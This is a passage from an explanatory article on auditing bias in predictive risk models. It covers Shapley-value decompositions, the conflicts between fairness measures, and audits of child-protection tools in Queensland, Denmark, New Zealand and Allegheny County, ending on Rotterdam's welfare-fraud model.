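| **Chest X-rays**, by sex | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| **Adult** (income), by marital status | 0.989 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| **Crime** (in US communities), by ethnicity | 0.985 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| **Adult** (income), by sex | 0.935 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
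| **Skin conditions**, by skin type | 0.895 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| **German credit**, by age | 0.794 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| **COMPAS** (reoffending), by ethnicity | 0.694 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| **Folktables** (employment), by ethnicity | 0.682 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The four comparisons with the strongest proxies ended with the largest gaps. But these datasets differ in many other ways, so the researchers also weakened the proxies within a single dataset. They deleted the feature most strongly correlated with the group, retrained the second model, and repeated this until the model did no better than chance. After each deletion, changing the same share of outcomes tended to widen the gap less. The effect was clearer in Adult, which started with strong proxies, than in Folktables.

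The likely reason is that strong proxies let a model identify the people whose outcomes are wrong and lower its predictions for them specifically. With weak proxies, the false outcomes affect predictions for everyone. In Folktables, the true positive rate of the advantaged group fell as well, which kept the gap small. A small gap therefore doesn't prove that the target is sound.

Ceccon and colleagues could see the damage because they tested the models on unaltered outcomes. An agency that has only its own files cannot do this. The "unaltered" outcomes are also flawed. Those in COMPAS, for example, depend on whom the police arrest.

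### Dividing a gap among the features

If the target seems sound, the reviewer can ask which features produce the gap. This is easy for a linear score, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, so each feature's contribution to the gap in average scores is its weight times the difference between the groups' means for that feature. In this invented child-protection model, benefit receipt is 1 for families on benefits and 0 for others.

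| Feature | Weight | Mean in group A | Mean in group B | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Earlier contacts** | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1.0 |
| **Benefit receipt** | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.4 |
| **Total** | | | | 1.4 |

Group A's average score is 1.4 points higher, and earlier contacts account for 1.0 of those points. Any constant in the score is the same for both groups, so it cancels out. If the model converts its total into a probability, the split is exact only for the total.

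A feature that reveals the group perfectly contributes nothing to the gap if its weight is zero. Contributions can also offset each other. If support from relatives had a weight of −1 and group means of 0.7 and 0.3, it would contribute −0.4 and reduce the gap to 1.0. So the gap could be zero even when features make large contributions in opposite directions.

Deleting earlier contacts would probably not reduce the original gap to 0.4. When developers retrain the model, the weight on benefit receipt may rise to make up for some of the lost information. If it rose from 1 to 2, the gap would be 0.8.

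The calculation also doesn't explain why group A has more contacts. Its families may have more serious problems, or other people may report them more readily. Suppose independent research found that people were twice as likely to report group A as group B in the same circumstances. Group A's three contacts would then correspond to 1.5 at group B's reporting rate, and the contribution would fall to 0.5 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.25. The other 0.75 would come from the difference in reporting. The agency's own files could not show this difference because they contain only reported cases.

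A feature can also understate a group's risk. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examines a medical risk score that uses family history, which was less fully reported for Black participants. Without race, the score underestimated their risk. When the researchers added race, the Black share of the higher-risk half rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. Other factors may have contributed, but the example shows that a recorded value such as "no family history" can mean different things in different groups.

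### Shapley values

In many models, features have no fixed weights. A model might raise a family's score for earlier contacts only if the family also receives benefits, so the two features produce the increase jointly. Shapley values divide such joint effects among the features. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953 to share a payoff among cooperating players. The calculation adds features one at a time, records how much each one changes the result, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

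For example, suppose the difference in the share of families flagged is 10 percentage points when the model uses only earlier contacts, 4 points when it uses only benefit receipt, and 20 points when it uses both.

| Order | Added by earlier contacts | Added by benefit receipt |
|---|---|---|
| **Contacts first** | 10 | 10 |
| **Benefits first** | 16 | 4 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | 13 | 7 |

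The two values add up to the full gap of 20 points. The general formula, which Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, apply to unfairness, is

value of feature k = sum over all subsets of the other features of [S! × (N − S − 1)! / N!] × (gap with the subset and k − gap with the subset alone)

Here N is the number of features and S is the number in the subset. The factor in square brackets is the share of all orders in which exactly that subset comes before k. A model with 40 features has about 550 billion subsets for each feature, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

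*Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) defines Shapley values that add up to the difference between two groups' average predictions. For the linear score above, these values can reproduce the contributions of 1.0 and 0.4, as long as the software replaces missing features with their overall averages.

Amri-Jouidel and colleagues also calculate how each feature affects each group separately, which can matter when choosing a remedy. In one of their hypothetical examples, income raises acceptance rates for both men and women, but more for men. Reducing income's influence would narrow the gap by making both groups worse off. If marital status raised men's acceptance rate and lowered women's, reducing its influence would help women. According to most of the five related methods they applied to the Adult data, age and weekly working hours disadvantaged women, while marital status disadvantaged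 men.

Shapley values depend on how the software leaves a feature out. It can retrain the model without the feature, which *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) describes as the basic method, but this means explaining many models instead of one. It can keep the model and fill in values from other people, which may create impossible records. Or it can fill in values from similar people, which may give credit to an unused feature that is correlated with one the model uses. A report should state which method it used. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues also acknowledge that Shapley values can give too much importance to irrelevant features.

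*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proves that a model can fail to treat two groups equally even when each feature's contributions have the same distribution in both. For example, two features might each add one point half the time and subtract one point half the time, in both groups. In group A, their contributions always have the same sign, so everyone scores 2 or −2. In group B, the signs are always opposite, so everyone scores 0. At a threshold of 1, the model flags half of group A and nobody in group B.

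Dividing a gap among features also ignores how one feature influences another. For example, poverty may force a family to move, and frequent moves may prompt a school to report the family. *On Explaining Unfairness* describes an alternative that divides the gap among causal paths from group membership to the outcome. This requires a diagram of what causes what, and errors in the diagram can make the result wrong.

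### Real differences in need

Mediation analysis divides the association between group membership and an outcome into an indirect part, which operates through an intermediate factor such as income, and a direct part, which remains when income is the same. If most of the association is indirect, unequal income is the more likely explanation. The outcome may still be unfair, because discrimination may have caused the unequal income.

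*Refocusing algorithmic fairness on feature-level bias* (Parsons, Girwar and colleagues, October 2026) shows how this works alongside the other checks. It proposes a six-step review called FL-BIAS (Feature-Level Bias Identification And Sensemaking). The researchers tested the review on 112,872 patients of Dutch general practices, using records from 2016 to predict who would go into hospital in 2017. The "non-Western" group was the 18,244 patients (16.2%) who were born in one of ten countries or had a parent who was. This category was official at the time, but disputed. The main features were 32 broad groups of diagnoses, along with age, sex and socioeconomic status (based on household income and wealth).

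| Step | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Compare the groups' data** | Compared age, socioeconomic status and diagnoses | 28.5% of the non-Western group had low socioeconomic status, compared with 8.0% of the Dutch group |
| **2. Examine the structure of the data** | Mapped which diagnoses tend to occur together | Little difference, but the maps captured only about 15% of the variation |
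| **3. Look for confounders and proxies** | Ran a mediation analysis | Socioeconomic status appeared to explain the association between migration background and hospital admission |
| **4. Compare the models' performance** | Trained several models on different versions of the data | The main model missed 33.3% of Dutch and 34.9% of non-Western patients who went into hospital |
| **5. Compare the features' influence** | Compared weights and Shapley values | Cancer had a larger weight in a model trained only on non-Western patients |
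| **6. Trace the errors to features** | Calculated Shapley values for prediction errors | Cancer contributed less to missed cases in the non-Western group |

Non-Western patients were admitted to hospital slightly less often (9.1% compared with 9.8%), but they were almost four years younger on average. In the mediation analysis, which adjusted for age and sex, lower socioeconomic status raised their admission rate by an estimated 0.6 or so percentage points. The direct effect of migration background was not statistically significant (p = 0.68). Parsons and colleagues conclude that there is no direct effect, but a non-significant result shows only that they did not detect one.

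The indirect effect is also fragile. The analysis assumes that no unmeasured factor influences both socioeconomic status and hospital admission. The researchers tested how much the result depends on this assumption by supposing that the variation their models could not explain in one was correlated with the unexplained variation in the other. A correlation of only −0.1 eliminated the indirect effect. Long-term illness could plausibly produce such a correlation, since it can both reduce income and lead to a hospital stay. The measure of socioeconomic status also omitted education and occupation because 30% of those data were missing.

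The difference in false negative rates is small enough to be due to chance. If the overall admission rate applied to the test data, only about 425 of the non-Western patients in it were admitted, so the difference is uncertain by about five percentage points either way. The difference was similar when the researchers trained the model on equal numbers of Dutch and non-Western patients.

Parsons and colleagues describe the overall bias as modestly favourable to non-Western patients, even though the model missed slightly more of them. The published figures imply a false positive rate of about 29% for non-Western patients and 32% for Dutch patients, so the model wrongly flagged non-Western patients less often and was more accurate for them overall. But if a flag leads to extra care, missing someone who needs it is a more serious error than flagging someone who doesn't.

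The finding on cancer is the hardest to interpret. If cancer predicts admission more strongly for non-Western patients, the single cancer weight in a model trained on everyone should be too low for them. Cancer should then contribute more to the missed cases in that group, but it contributed less, probably in part because it was less common among non-Western patients (2.6% compared with 5.6%). Parsons and colleagues suggest that lower participation in cancer screening may lead to later diagnosis and so to more hospital stays. They had no data on screening or cancer stage, but they propose separate features for early and advanced cancer, which would help test the idea.

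The study therefore provides leads for further investigation more than an explanation. Its main model was also weak, since only about 18% of the patients it flagged were admitted to hospital. The non-Western group combined recent migrants with people born in the Netherlands. A more basic problem is that the target, hospital admission, depends on access to care as well as on illness. A missing diagnosis can also mean either that a patient was healthy or that nobody recorded the disease.

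Access to care can also distort error rates. Wang, Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, tested models that predict which patients will return to hospital, using 10.6 million hospital stays in Maryland and Florida. False positive rates were higher for Black and low-income patients, and false negative rates were higher for White and better-off patients. Wang and colleagues warn that these rates may reflect gaps in care. Some "false positives" could be people who needed to return to hospital and did not, so the rates may not show that the models favour Black patients, even if a flag brings extra help.

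### Why fairness measures conflict

Some differences between groups are unavoidable, even with a sound target and accurate features. If the outcome is more common in one group, an imperfect model generally cannot be calibrated within each group and also have equal error rates across groups, though both seem reasonable requirements. Calibration within each group means, for example, that 30% of the people in each group who score 0.3 have the outcome.

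In *Predictably unequal*, Paulus and Kent (2020) illustrate this with two groups of 100 people. The outcome occurs for 20 people in the first group and 30 in the second.

| | First group | Second group, same error rates | Second group, flag has the same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People flagged** | 32 | 38 | 54 |
| **Flagged people with the outcome** | 16 (50%) | 24 (63%) | 27 (50%) |
| **False positive rate** | 20% | 20% | 39% |
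| **False negative rate** | 20% | 20% | 10% |

When the error rates are the same in both groups, a flagged person has a 50% risk in the first group and a 63% risk in the second. Lowering the second figure to 50% requires flagging more people in that group, which almost doubles its false positive rate.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expresses the connection in one equation:

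false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − V) / V] × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the base rate, and V is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. If V and the false negative rate are the same in two groups with different base rates, the false positive rates must differ. In the COMPAS data Chouldechova used, the reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. With V and the false negative rate equal, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times as high. This explains why journalists at ProPublica could show that COMPAS had unequal error rates while its developer, Northpointe, could show that defendants rated high-risk reoffended at roughly the same rate in both groups.

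A more general result concerns the scores themselves, with no threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove it for any method of scoring, including human judgement, and a simple version of the argument is short. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, p. Suppose people with the outcome have the same average score, x, in both groups, and people without it have the same average score, y. Then

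p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, which can be rearranged as y = p × (1 − x + y)

Since x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the equation can hold for both only if 1 − x + y = 0. Then y = 0 and x = 1, so the model has to predict perfectly, giving a score of 1 to everyone with the outcome and 0 to everyone else. Kleinberg and colleagues show that satisfying the conditions approximately also requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

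Which measure matters more depends partly on what happens to the people a model flags. The young reviewers of the Californian suicide model recognised this when they preferred false positives to false negatives. Paulus and Kent likewise distinguish predictions used to ration help, where people want a high score, from those used to impose something unwelcome, such as an investigation for child abuse.

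Equalising a rate does not necessarily help anyone. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that making predictions worse for a group can lower its false positive rate. The rate can also fall because more low-risk people enter the data. If a court wrongly detains 20 of 100 defendants who would not reoffend, the rate is 20%. If police then arrest another 100 people who would not reoffend, and the court releases them all, the rate falls to 10% even though the court still wrongly detains 20 people.

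The mathematics also depends on the recorded outcomes, which may be wrong. In the earlier example of two districts, the true fraud rates were equal, but an agency could cite the recorded rates of 3.6% for group A and 2.4% for group B to argue that unequal error rates were unavoidable.

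## Audits of child-protection models

Nobody has a complete record of child maltreatment, so developers of child-protection models rely on proxy targets, such as another investigation or the removal of a child from home. Researchers have examined such models in Australia, the United States, Denmark and New Zealand.

| Tool | Target | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Family Risk Assessment**, Queensland | Another investigation within a year | 17,851 children investigated in 2018 |
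| **Allegheny Family Screening Tool**, Pennsylvania | Removal from home within two years | 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 |
| **Decision Support**, Denmark | A placement outside the home, a severe report or a preventive measure within six months | The model's formula and a pilot on 208 cases |
| **Research models**, New Zealand | A finding of maltreatment, a family plan or another accepted report within four years | 16,233 children whose records the developer kept for testing |

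### Investigations and removals as targets

Investigations, like arrests, depend partly on how closely people are watched, since families who have more contact with police, hospitals and welfare offices can attract more reports for the same behaviour.

Removal is a narrower target, and in Pennsylvania it requires a court order. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) treat it as a sign of severe maltreatment in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, though they concede that removal decisions can be mistaken or biased. They cite research from Michigan by Baron and colleagues, who found that reports about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than reports about White children with the same potential for future maltreatment. A model trained on such removals would count part of that difference as risk.

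Features that count earlier contact with the agency have the same weakness. A New Zealand government analysis, *Factors associated with disparities experienced by Māori children*, examined how children first reach each stage of the system and left out repeat reports. The analysts expected ethnic differences in repeat reports to be similar or smaller, because earlier involvement would capture some or all of those differences. If they were right, a model that includes earlier involvement already contains much of the information that ethnicity would add.

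### Queensland's two criteria of equity

Queensland caseworkers must complete the Family Risk Assessment whenever they investigate a report. The form has 28 items, and staff add up points on one scale for abuse and another for neglect. A high score on either scale produces a high-risk rating and a recommendation to intervene. The form's US developers chose items that correlated with later contact with child-protection agencies, and the items do not include race.

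Jenkins and Tilbury followed the children, just over a third of whom were Indigenous, for a year after the assessment. They judged the form by two criteria. The first, avoidance of prejudice, means that a tool's conclusions about individuals should not be based on the average behaviour of a group. The second, comparative validity, means that a tool should be equally accurate for each group.

For the first criterion, they measured how closely each item was linked with Indigenous status and with another investigation. They used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link).

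| Item | Indigenous children | Other children | Link with Indigenous status | Link with another investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two or more earlier investigations** | 62.0% | 43.2% | 0.192 | 0.122 |
| **Earlier intervention with the household** | 42.4% | 26.1% | 0.167 | 0.089 |
| **Parent has a criminal history** | 51.3% | 34.8% | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| **Parent was abused or neglected as a child** | 45.6% | 31.0% | 0.145 | 0.068 |
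| **Family is homeless** | 5.5% | 3.4% | 0.051 | 0.026 |

Of the 28 items, 21 were more common among Indigenous children, and all 21 were more strongly linked to Indigenous status than to another investigation. Each was less than twice as common among Indigenous children, so a test of single features, such as Sharma's, would flag none at the thresholds discussed earlier. Their effect comes from adding them together. Jenkins and Tilbury argue that if the items predict well enough to use, they are also too closely tied to race to be fair.

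That is a very demanding standard, because where one group is poorer and has been through more investigations, almost any measure of hardship will have some link with the group. The homelessness item has a more basic fault. It adds points even though homelessness was less common among children who went on to another investigation (3.2%) than among those who did not (4.5%). The same was true of inadequate physical care. Perhaps services had already helped these families. Both items also raised scores more often for Indigenous children.

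The items also explained less than half of the difference between the groups. Indigenous children had new investigations at 1.43 times the rate of other children. Among children with the same answers on all 28 items, the ratio was still 1.24.

The form did no better on the second criterion. The first three rows below are published results, and the last follows from the published counts.

| | Indigenous children | Other children |
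|---|---|---|
| **Share flagged for intervention** | 52.3% | 33.6% |
| **False positive rate** | 48.9% | 31.7% |
| **False negative rate** | 39.0% | 59.0% |
| **Flagged children who had another investigation** | 32.7% | 25.0% |

Earlier US studies by people connected with the form's developer relied on the measure in the last row. In Michigan, 28% of Black children and 30% of White children rated very high risk had confirmed maltreatment within a year. Jenkins and Tilbury reject this comparison for groups with different base rates. In Queensland, it would suggest the form was too lenient towards Indigenous children, while the false positive rates suggest it was too harsh. The two measures conflict partly because 28% of Indigenous children and 21% of others had another investigation. The study cannot establish how much of that difference came from maltreatment and how much from closer scrutiny.

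### Whether Queensland's caseworkers corrected the form

Caseworkers may reject the form's recommendation, and the department tells them to consider colonisation, disadvantage and different ways of raising children when assessing Indigenous families. Jenkins and Tilbury found little sign that this made a difference. When the form recommended intervention, staff intervened for 37.1% of Indigenous children and 38.9% of others, a gap small enough to be due to chance. When it recommended closing the case, they intervened for 6.3% of Indigenous children and 5.2% of others.

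The false positive rate for the caseworkers' own decisions was 23.3% for Indigenous children and 17.1% for others. The gap had shrunk from 17 percentage points to 6, but mainly because staff rejected most recommendations to intervene for both groups. They were no more cautious about the recommendations for Indigenous children than about those for other children.

These error rates are a poor test of the caseworkers' judgement. The study counts an opened case as a mistake if no investigation followed, but the intervention may have helped the family, or the open case may have made a new investigation unnecessary. In the published counts, 25% of the Indigenous children whose cases staff opened had another investigation, compared with 29% of those whose cases they did not open. The figures for other children were 18% and 21%.

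Jenkins and Tilbury examined the form's logic and its numbers but did not review what each item implies about families. Such a review would raise questions about the list, because every item apart from the number of children and the age of the youngest records a problem, a disability or past contact with the authorities. No item records a strength, such as help from relatives.

The 2024 study concludes that Queensland should replace the form, because changing the points or thresholds would not alter how the items relate to the outcome in each group. The department, which supported the research, was already reviewing its assessment tools when the study appeared.

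### Denmark: an audit without the training data

Few outside researchers can get individual records like Queensland's. For *Failing Our Youngest*, Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara (2024) had only documents about Denmark's Decision Support tool, which they obtained through a freedom-of-information request. The documents contained the model's formula but no training data or full evaluation.

Danish caseworkers have 24 hours to make a first assessment of each report about a child, and the tool was meant to help them. Its developers trained it on about 120,000 reports from 2014 and 2015. They began with about 300 possible features, including the parents' origin, and an algorithm kept nine. One is the child's age, and five count recent reports, interventions and placements outside the home. The other three record whether the current report concerns a crime by the child, physical or sexual abuse, or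 a parent's substance abuse.

The model is a linear score, so anyone with the formula can calculate what each feature does. Each feature is first divided by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies. One extra year of age therefore adds

0.0541 / 4.8251 ≈ 0.011

to the total. A report of a parent's substance abuse adds 0.0245 / 0.2403 ≈ 0.102, about as much as nine extra years of age. A report of physical or sexual abuse adds about 0.148, or 13 years.

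The tool then converts the total to a score from 1 to 10, with a tenth of all predictions at each score. A 10 means that a child ranks in the top tenth, not that maltreatment is likely. The lowest total that receives a 10 is only about 0.24.

Hansen and colleagues entered invented children into the formula, changing one characteristic at a time.

| Invented child | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Newborn**, one report of a parent's substance abuse | 0.111 | 6 |
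| **12-year-old**, one report of, for example, skipping school | 0.143 | 7 |
| **17-year-old**, no reports | 0.155 | 8 |

The 17-year-old is a slightly artificial case because the tool scores children only after a report. The comparison between the newborn and the 12-year-old does not have this problem and is alarming on its own.

The pattern probably arose because Danish authorities receive more reports about teenagers and place more of them outside the home. Babies cannot tell anyone what is happening to them. The training data also left out children who had never been the subject of a report. Age may therefore have been a good predictor of the authorities' actions but a poor predictor of the danger a child was in. Hansen and colleagues call the result age discrimination. Age can be a legitimate consideration in child protection, but here it lowered the scores of the children least able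 to protect themselves.

The pilot ran in two municipalities from November 2018 to February 2019. In one case, a caseworker gave a 9 to a two-year-old reported for suspected neglect and kept that score after the tool gave a 1. In another, a caseworker gave a 4 to a 16-year-old reported for a crime, then raised it to 8 after seeing the tool's score of 10. Caseworkers changed their assessment in 21% of cases. Nobody told the families that an algorithm was involved.

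Some of the audit's other criticisms are weaker. Hansen and colleagues object that the developers standardised the data before setting aside a test sample, which lets information from that sample leak into training. That is bad practice, but with 120,000 reports the averages would hardly have changed. They also point out that a placement in the past year slightly lowers the total, but the same placement also counts among those of the past five years, so overall it raises the total.

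Their more serious criticism is of the target, which includes preventive measures. Under Danish law, these range from practical help and youth clubs to foster care, and the documents do not specify which ones the developers counted. If they counted them all, a family that accepted practical help could be recorded as a case of maltreatment, while a richer family that paid for the same help would not appear in the data. Poorer municipalities did use more preventive measures (correlation 0.48). A high score may also persuade caseworkers to start the measure that the model predicts, which would make the prediction come true.

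This part of the audit comes close to a review of framing, since it examines what counts as evidence against a family in the model. But without individual records, Hansen and colleagues could not calculate error rates or compare ethnic groups. The developers have since built a more complex version, which they describe as unbiased by gender and ethnicity but heavily skewed by social class. Hansen and colleagues found no published evidence for the claim about gender and ethnicity. Doubts among legal experts had already led to a pause in further pilots by the time of the audit.

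### New Zealand: narrowing the gap in error rates

New Zealand was early to consider such tools. ANZSOG's *Governing by Algorithm* (2022) traces the idea in that country to a 2012 paper by a University of Auckland team led by the economist Rhema Vaithianathan. The team used linked government records of children in families that had received a benefit. The data did not include families that had never claimed a benefit, so poverty influenced who could get a score before anyone had chosen a feature.

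In the doctoral thesis *Potential Unfairness Associated with the Development of Predictive Risk Models*, Barmomanesh (2025) tested newer models on children reported to the authorities between April 2017 and March 2018. The 250 features came from child-protection, benefit, sentencing, mental-health and census records. No agency used these models on real cases.

The thesis finds that adding benefit, sentencing, mental-health and census data to the child-protection and demographic records improved accuracy by about one percentage point, or 162 more correct predictions among the 16,233 test children. Barmomanesh considers the gain worthwhile because mistakes can do so much harm. A reviewer might still ask whether it justifies using parents' benefit claims, criminal sentences and mental-health treatment to score their children.

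The standard model had similar AUCs for Māori and other children, and the same score meant roughly the same risk in both groups, but the error rates were very different. Barmomanesh then trained a constrained model, whose weights had to predict well while limiting the differences between the groups in flags and errors.

| | Standard: Māori | Standard: others | Constrained: Māori | Constrained: others |
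|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share flagged** | 77% | 48% | 69% | 59% |
| **False positive rate** | 62% | 32% | 52% | 43% |
| **False negative rate** | 14% | 36% | 21% | 26% |

The constraint reduced the gap in false positive rates from 30 percentage points to 9, while the overall AUC fell only from 0.719 to 0.712. Most of the improvement remained when Barmomanesh tested the model on 53,997 children from the following year. A more sophisticated type of model without the constraint had almost the same gap as the standard one.

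But the constraint mostly moved errors from one group to the other. The model wrongly flagged fewer Māori children and more non-Māori children, and it missed more Māori children who later had the outcome. The overall false positive rate rose from 46.3% to 47.1%, and the scores became less well calibrated within each group.

Whether this is an improvement depends on what the target measures. The published rates imply that about 64% of Māori children and 51% of others had the outcome. If Māori families attract more reports for the same behaviour, some of the standard model's flags that were counted as correct were probably undeserved, and lower scores for Māori children may be a reasonable correction. If the difference reflects need, the constrained model overlooks more Māori children who need help. The linked records cannot distinguish between these explanations, because reports and agency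 decisions determine the outcome.

Barmomanesh consulted Māori advisers about the use of the data and the possible effects on Māori families. The fairness tests were numerical and did not cover what the 250 features imply about parents.

### Allegheny County's features and design choices

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool has been in use since August 2016. Pennsylvania requires counties to investigate every report of abuse as state law defines it, but screeners decide whether to investigate other reports, most of which allege neglect. The tool gives screeners a score from 1 to 20, based on the child's birth record and on records of earlier reports, courts, jail and other county services. It does not use race.

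If the score is above 17 and the household includes a child aged 16 or under, the default is to investigate, and only a supervisor can approve closing the report. The investigators who visit the family do not see the score.

Some of these design choices affect groups differently even if the model is accurate. The tool scores every child in a household but shows the screener only the highest score. If each child had an independent 10% chance of a high score, the chance that the screener would see one would be 10% for a household with one child and 27% for a household with three. The real difference is probably smaller because siblings share much of their data. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that cases involving Black children tended to include more children, so the rule may raise the scores shown for Black families.

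The choice of records matters too. As in Denmark, a parent who gets help from the county leaves records that a parent who pays for help privately may not.

The ACLU, a US civil-liberties organisation, led an audit that covered the tool's features and design choices as well as its error rates. Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill had already given the county an ethical analysis in 2017, and the county published a written response that year.

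The main argument for the tool is that screeners could already look up most of this information but had little guidance on how to weigh it, and the county could not check whether they had looked. The county presents the tool as a way to make these decisions better and more consistent, and staff still make the final decision. In July 2026, Rittenhouse and colleagues described the tool as still in use, in a third version dating from 2019.

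### Comparison with unaided caseworkers

A biased tool might still be an improvement if staff were more biased without it. Rittenhouse and colleagues tested this by comparing Allegheny's decisions before and after the county introduced its tool in August 2016. To compare similar cases, they calculated the scores that earlier reports would have received.

| Gap between reports involving Black and White children | Before the tool | Estimated change |
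|---|---|---|
| **Investigated** | 10.9 points | −3.3 points |
| **Investigated**, among similar reports with the same score | 6.4 points | −3.1 points |
| **Investigated**, among reports with scores of 18 to 20 | 9.2 points | −6.0 points |
| **Child removed within three months** | 3.5 points | −1.7 points |

The largest change was among the highest-scoring reports, where the tool made investigation the default. Before the tool, screeners had been more willing to close such reports when the children were White. Differences between individual screeners also shrank.

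The result for removals is less certain. To allow for other changes over time, the researchers used the abuse reports that the county always investigates as a comparison group. They estimated a fall of 1.7 points, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 3.5 points to no change. The overall gap in investigations narrowed at first but then widened again, though the improvement among the highest scores lasted.

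Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that decisions improved for both groups. Out of every 1,000 reports involving Black children, the number that screeners closed but that led to a removal within six months fell from 30 to 27. For White children it fell from 15 to 12. The number of investigations without a removal in the next six months fell from 428 to 412 for Black children and from 370 to 356 for White children. The paper calls these false negative and false positive rates, but they are shares of all reports, so they can't be compared with the error rates from Queensland or New Zealand. Among the highest scores, investigations without a removal became more common.

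This is the best evidence that a child-protection tool narrowed racial gaps in practice, but it has limits. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool, still work with the county, and have interests in a data consultancy, all of which the paper discloses. The data end in 2019. The study tests a score together with a rule that makes investigation the default, so a score alone might have a different effect. It also uses removals to judge whether a decision was right, and cannot correct for bias in those removals.

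The tool seems to have narrowed the gap partly by sending more high-scoring White families to investigation. Those children benefit if investigations lead to help, but if investigations mostly cause fear and intrusion, the county has become more equal by burdening more people. Rittenhouse and colleagues think high-risk children may benefit even when they stay with their families, but acknowledge that the harms and benefits of an investigation are unknown.

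Other research supports parts of their case. They cite an experiment by Grimon and Mills (2022), who gave staff access to a risk score at random. Access reduced hospital stays for child injuries and racial differences in contact with the agency. Random assignment is a stronger design than a comparison over time, but only 4% of the children were Black. Another team found that when a technical fault in Allegheny produced some wrong scores, screeners were less likely to follow them, which suggests that they did not accept scores blindly.

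A 2022 study of Allegheny by Cheng and colleagues concluded that staff reduced the algorithm's racial disparities. It compared staff who had the tool with a hypothetical system in which the tool decided alone, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues compared staff with and without the tool, so both could be right. Jenkins and Tilbury doubt the 2022 conclusion, however. They point out that staff more often overrode the tool to investigate Black families and to leave White families alone. The error totals became more equal largely because staff missed more White children, and decisions became less accurate for both groups.

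The New Zealand results are less favourable to the tools. Barmomanesh compared the constrained model with the decisions staff had made about the same children.

| | Staff | Constrained model |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of children taken on or flagged** | 53% | 64% |
| **False positive rate** | 42% | 47% |
| **False negative rate** | 38% | 23% |
| **Correct decisions** | 60% | 67% |

The model made more correct decisions than the staff, but it also flagged many more children. A fairer comparison would have raised the model's threshold until it flagged 53%, as the staff did. The staff's decisions could also affect the outcome, since taking on a case might lead to a finding of maltreatment or prevent later harm.

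In the thesis, staff had a false positive rate of about 43% for Māori children, almost the same as for all children. The standard model's rate for Māori children was 62%, and even the constrained model's was 52%. Some of the thesis's separate figures for staff decisions are inconsistent with its totals, so this comparison may be unreliable. If it is right, the standard model would have created a large gap where staff had almost none. An agency would therefore need to measure its own staff's decisions before claiming that a tool will reduce disparities.

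Agencies have reached different decisions about child-protection algorithms. Oregon stopped using one after concerns about its effect on Black families, and California dropped plans for another partly for the same reason. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that such concerns should not automatically rule out a tool, but warn other agencies not to assume that Allegheny's results apply to them.

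## Audits of models that flag welfare claimants for investigation

Welfare agencies use predictive models to rank recipients or applications, then investigate those with the highest scores. The models are trained to predict what past investigators recorded, which may include honest mistakes as well as fraud.

A fraud flag mainly brings scrutiny, whereas a high score from a child-protection model can lead to help. Dutch investigators can demand bank statements, summon people to city hall and visit their homes. In Rotterdam, they reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, describes small errors in Rotterdam that led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands or the loss of all benefits. Even if investigators find nothing wrong, a new applicant may have to wait longer for the money.

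### How journalists obtained Rotterdam's model

The journalists spent nearly two years sending freedom-of-information requests to governments across Europe. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam gave them enough to examine a model in detail. It disclosed the source code, the list of features, internal evaluations and eventually the trained model itself. Citing privacy, it refused to release the training data and sent charts of each feature instead. But the file behind the charts contained the real records, without names or postcodes, and the journalists used them. The city later confirmed that it had shared the records by mistake and asked the journalists to delete them.

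Rotterdam built the model with the consultancy Accenture and used it from 2017 to 2021 to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients. Its 315 features included age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills, relationships and caseworkers' opinions, some of them about people's appearance. The model consisted of 500 decision trees, each a sequence of up to nine yes-or-no questions that ended in a number. Each tree corrected some of the errors of the earlier ones, and the software combined all the numbers into a score between 0 and 1. Each year, the city typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 people with the highest scores.

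### Changing one feature at a time

A model like this has no list of weights showing what each feature does, so the journalists experimented on it. To test gender, they made two copies of the training records, marked everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and left everything else unchanged. They then counted how many people in each copy scored above a threshold, which they set at the top 10% of scores in the original records. Any difference between the two counts must come from the gender feature.

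The journalists also compared the real men and women in the data, whose scores also reflect their other differences. The two methods can give quite different answers. Parents were about 1.7 times as common above the threshold as in the data overall, but when the journalists gave everyone one child, the figure was only 1.09. Most of the original difference therefore came from other features that correlate with being a parent, such as past relationships. But real women scored only about 0.01 higher than real men on average, and changing only gender widened the gap to almost 0.02, so other features had partly offset the effect of gender.

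The journalists identified more than 130 dependencies between features and changed the linked features together to avoid creating impossible people, such as a parent with no children. Some unlikely people remained, such as a person over 60 with a young child.

| Characteristic | What the journalists compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
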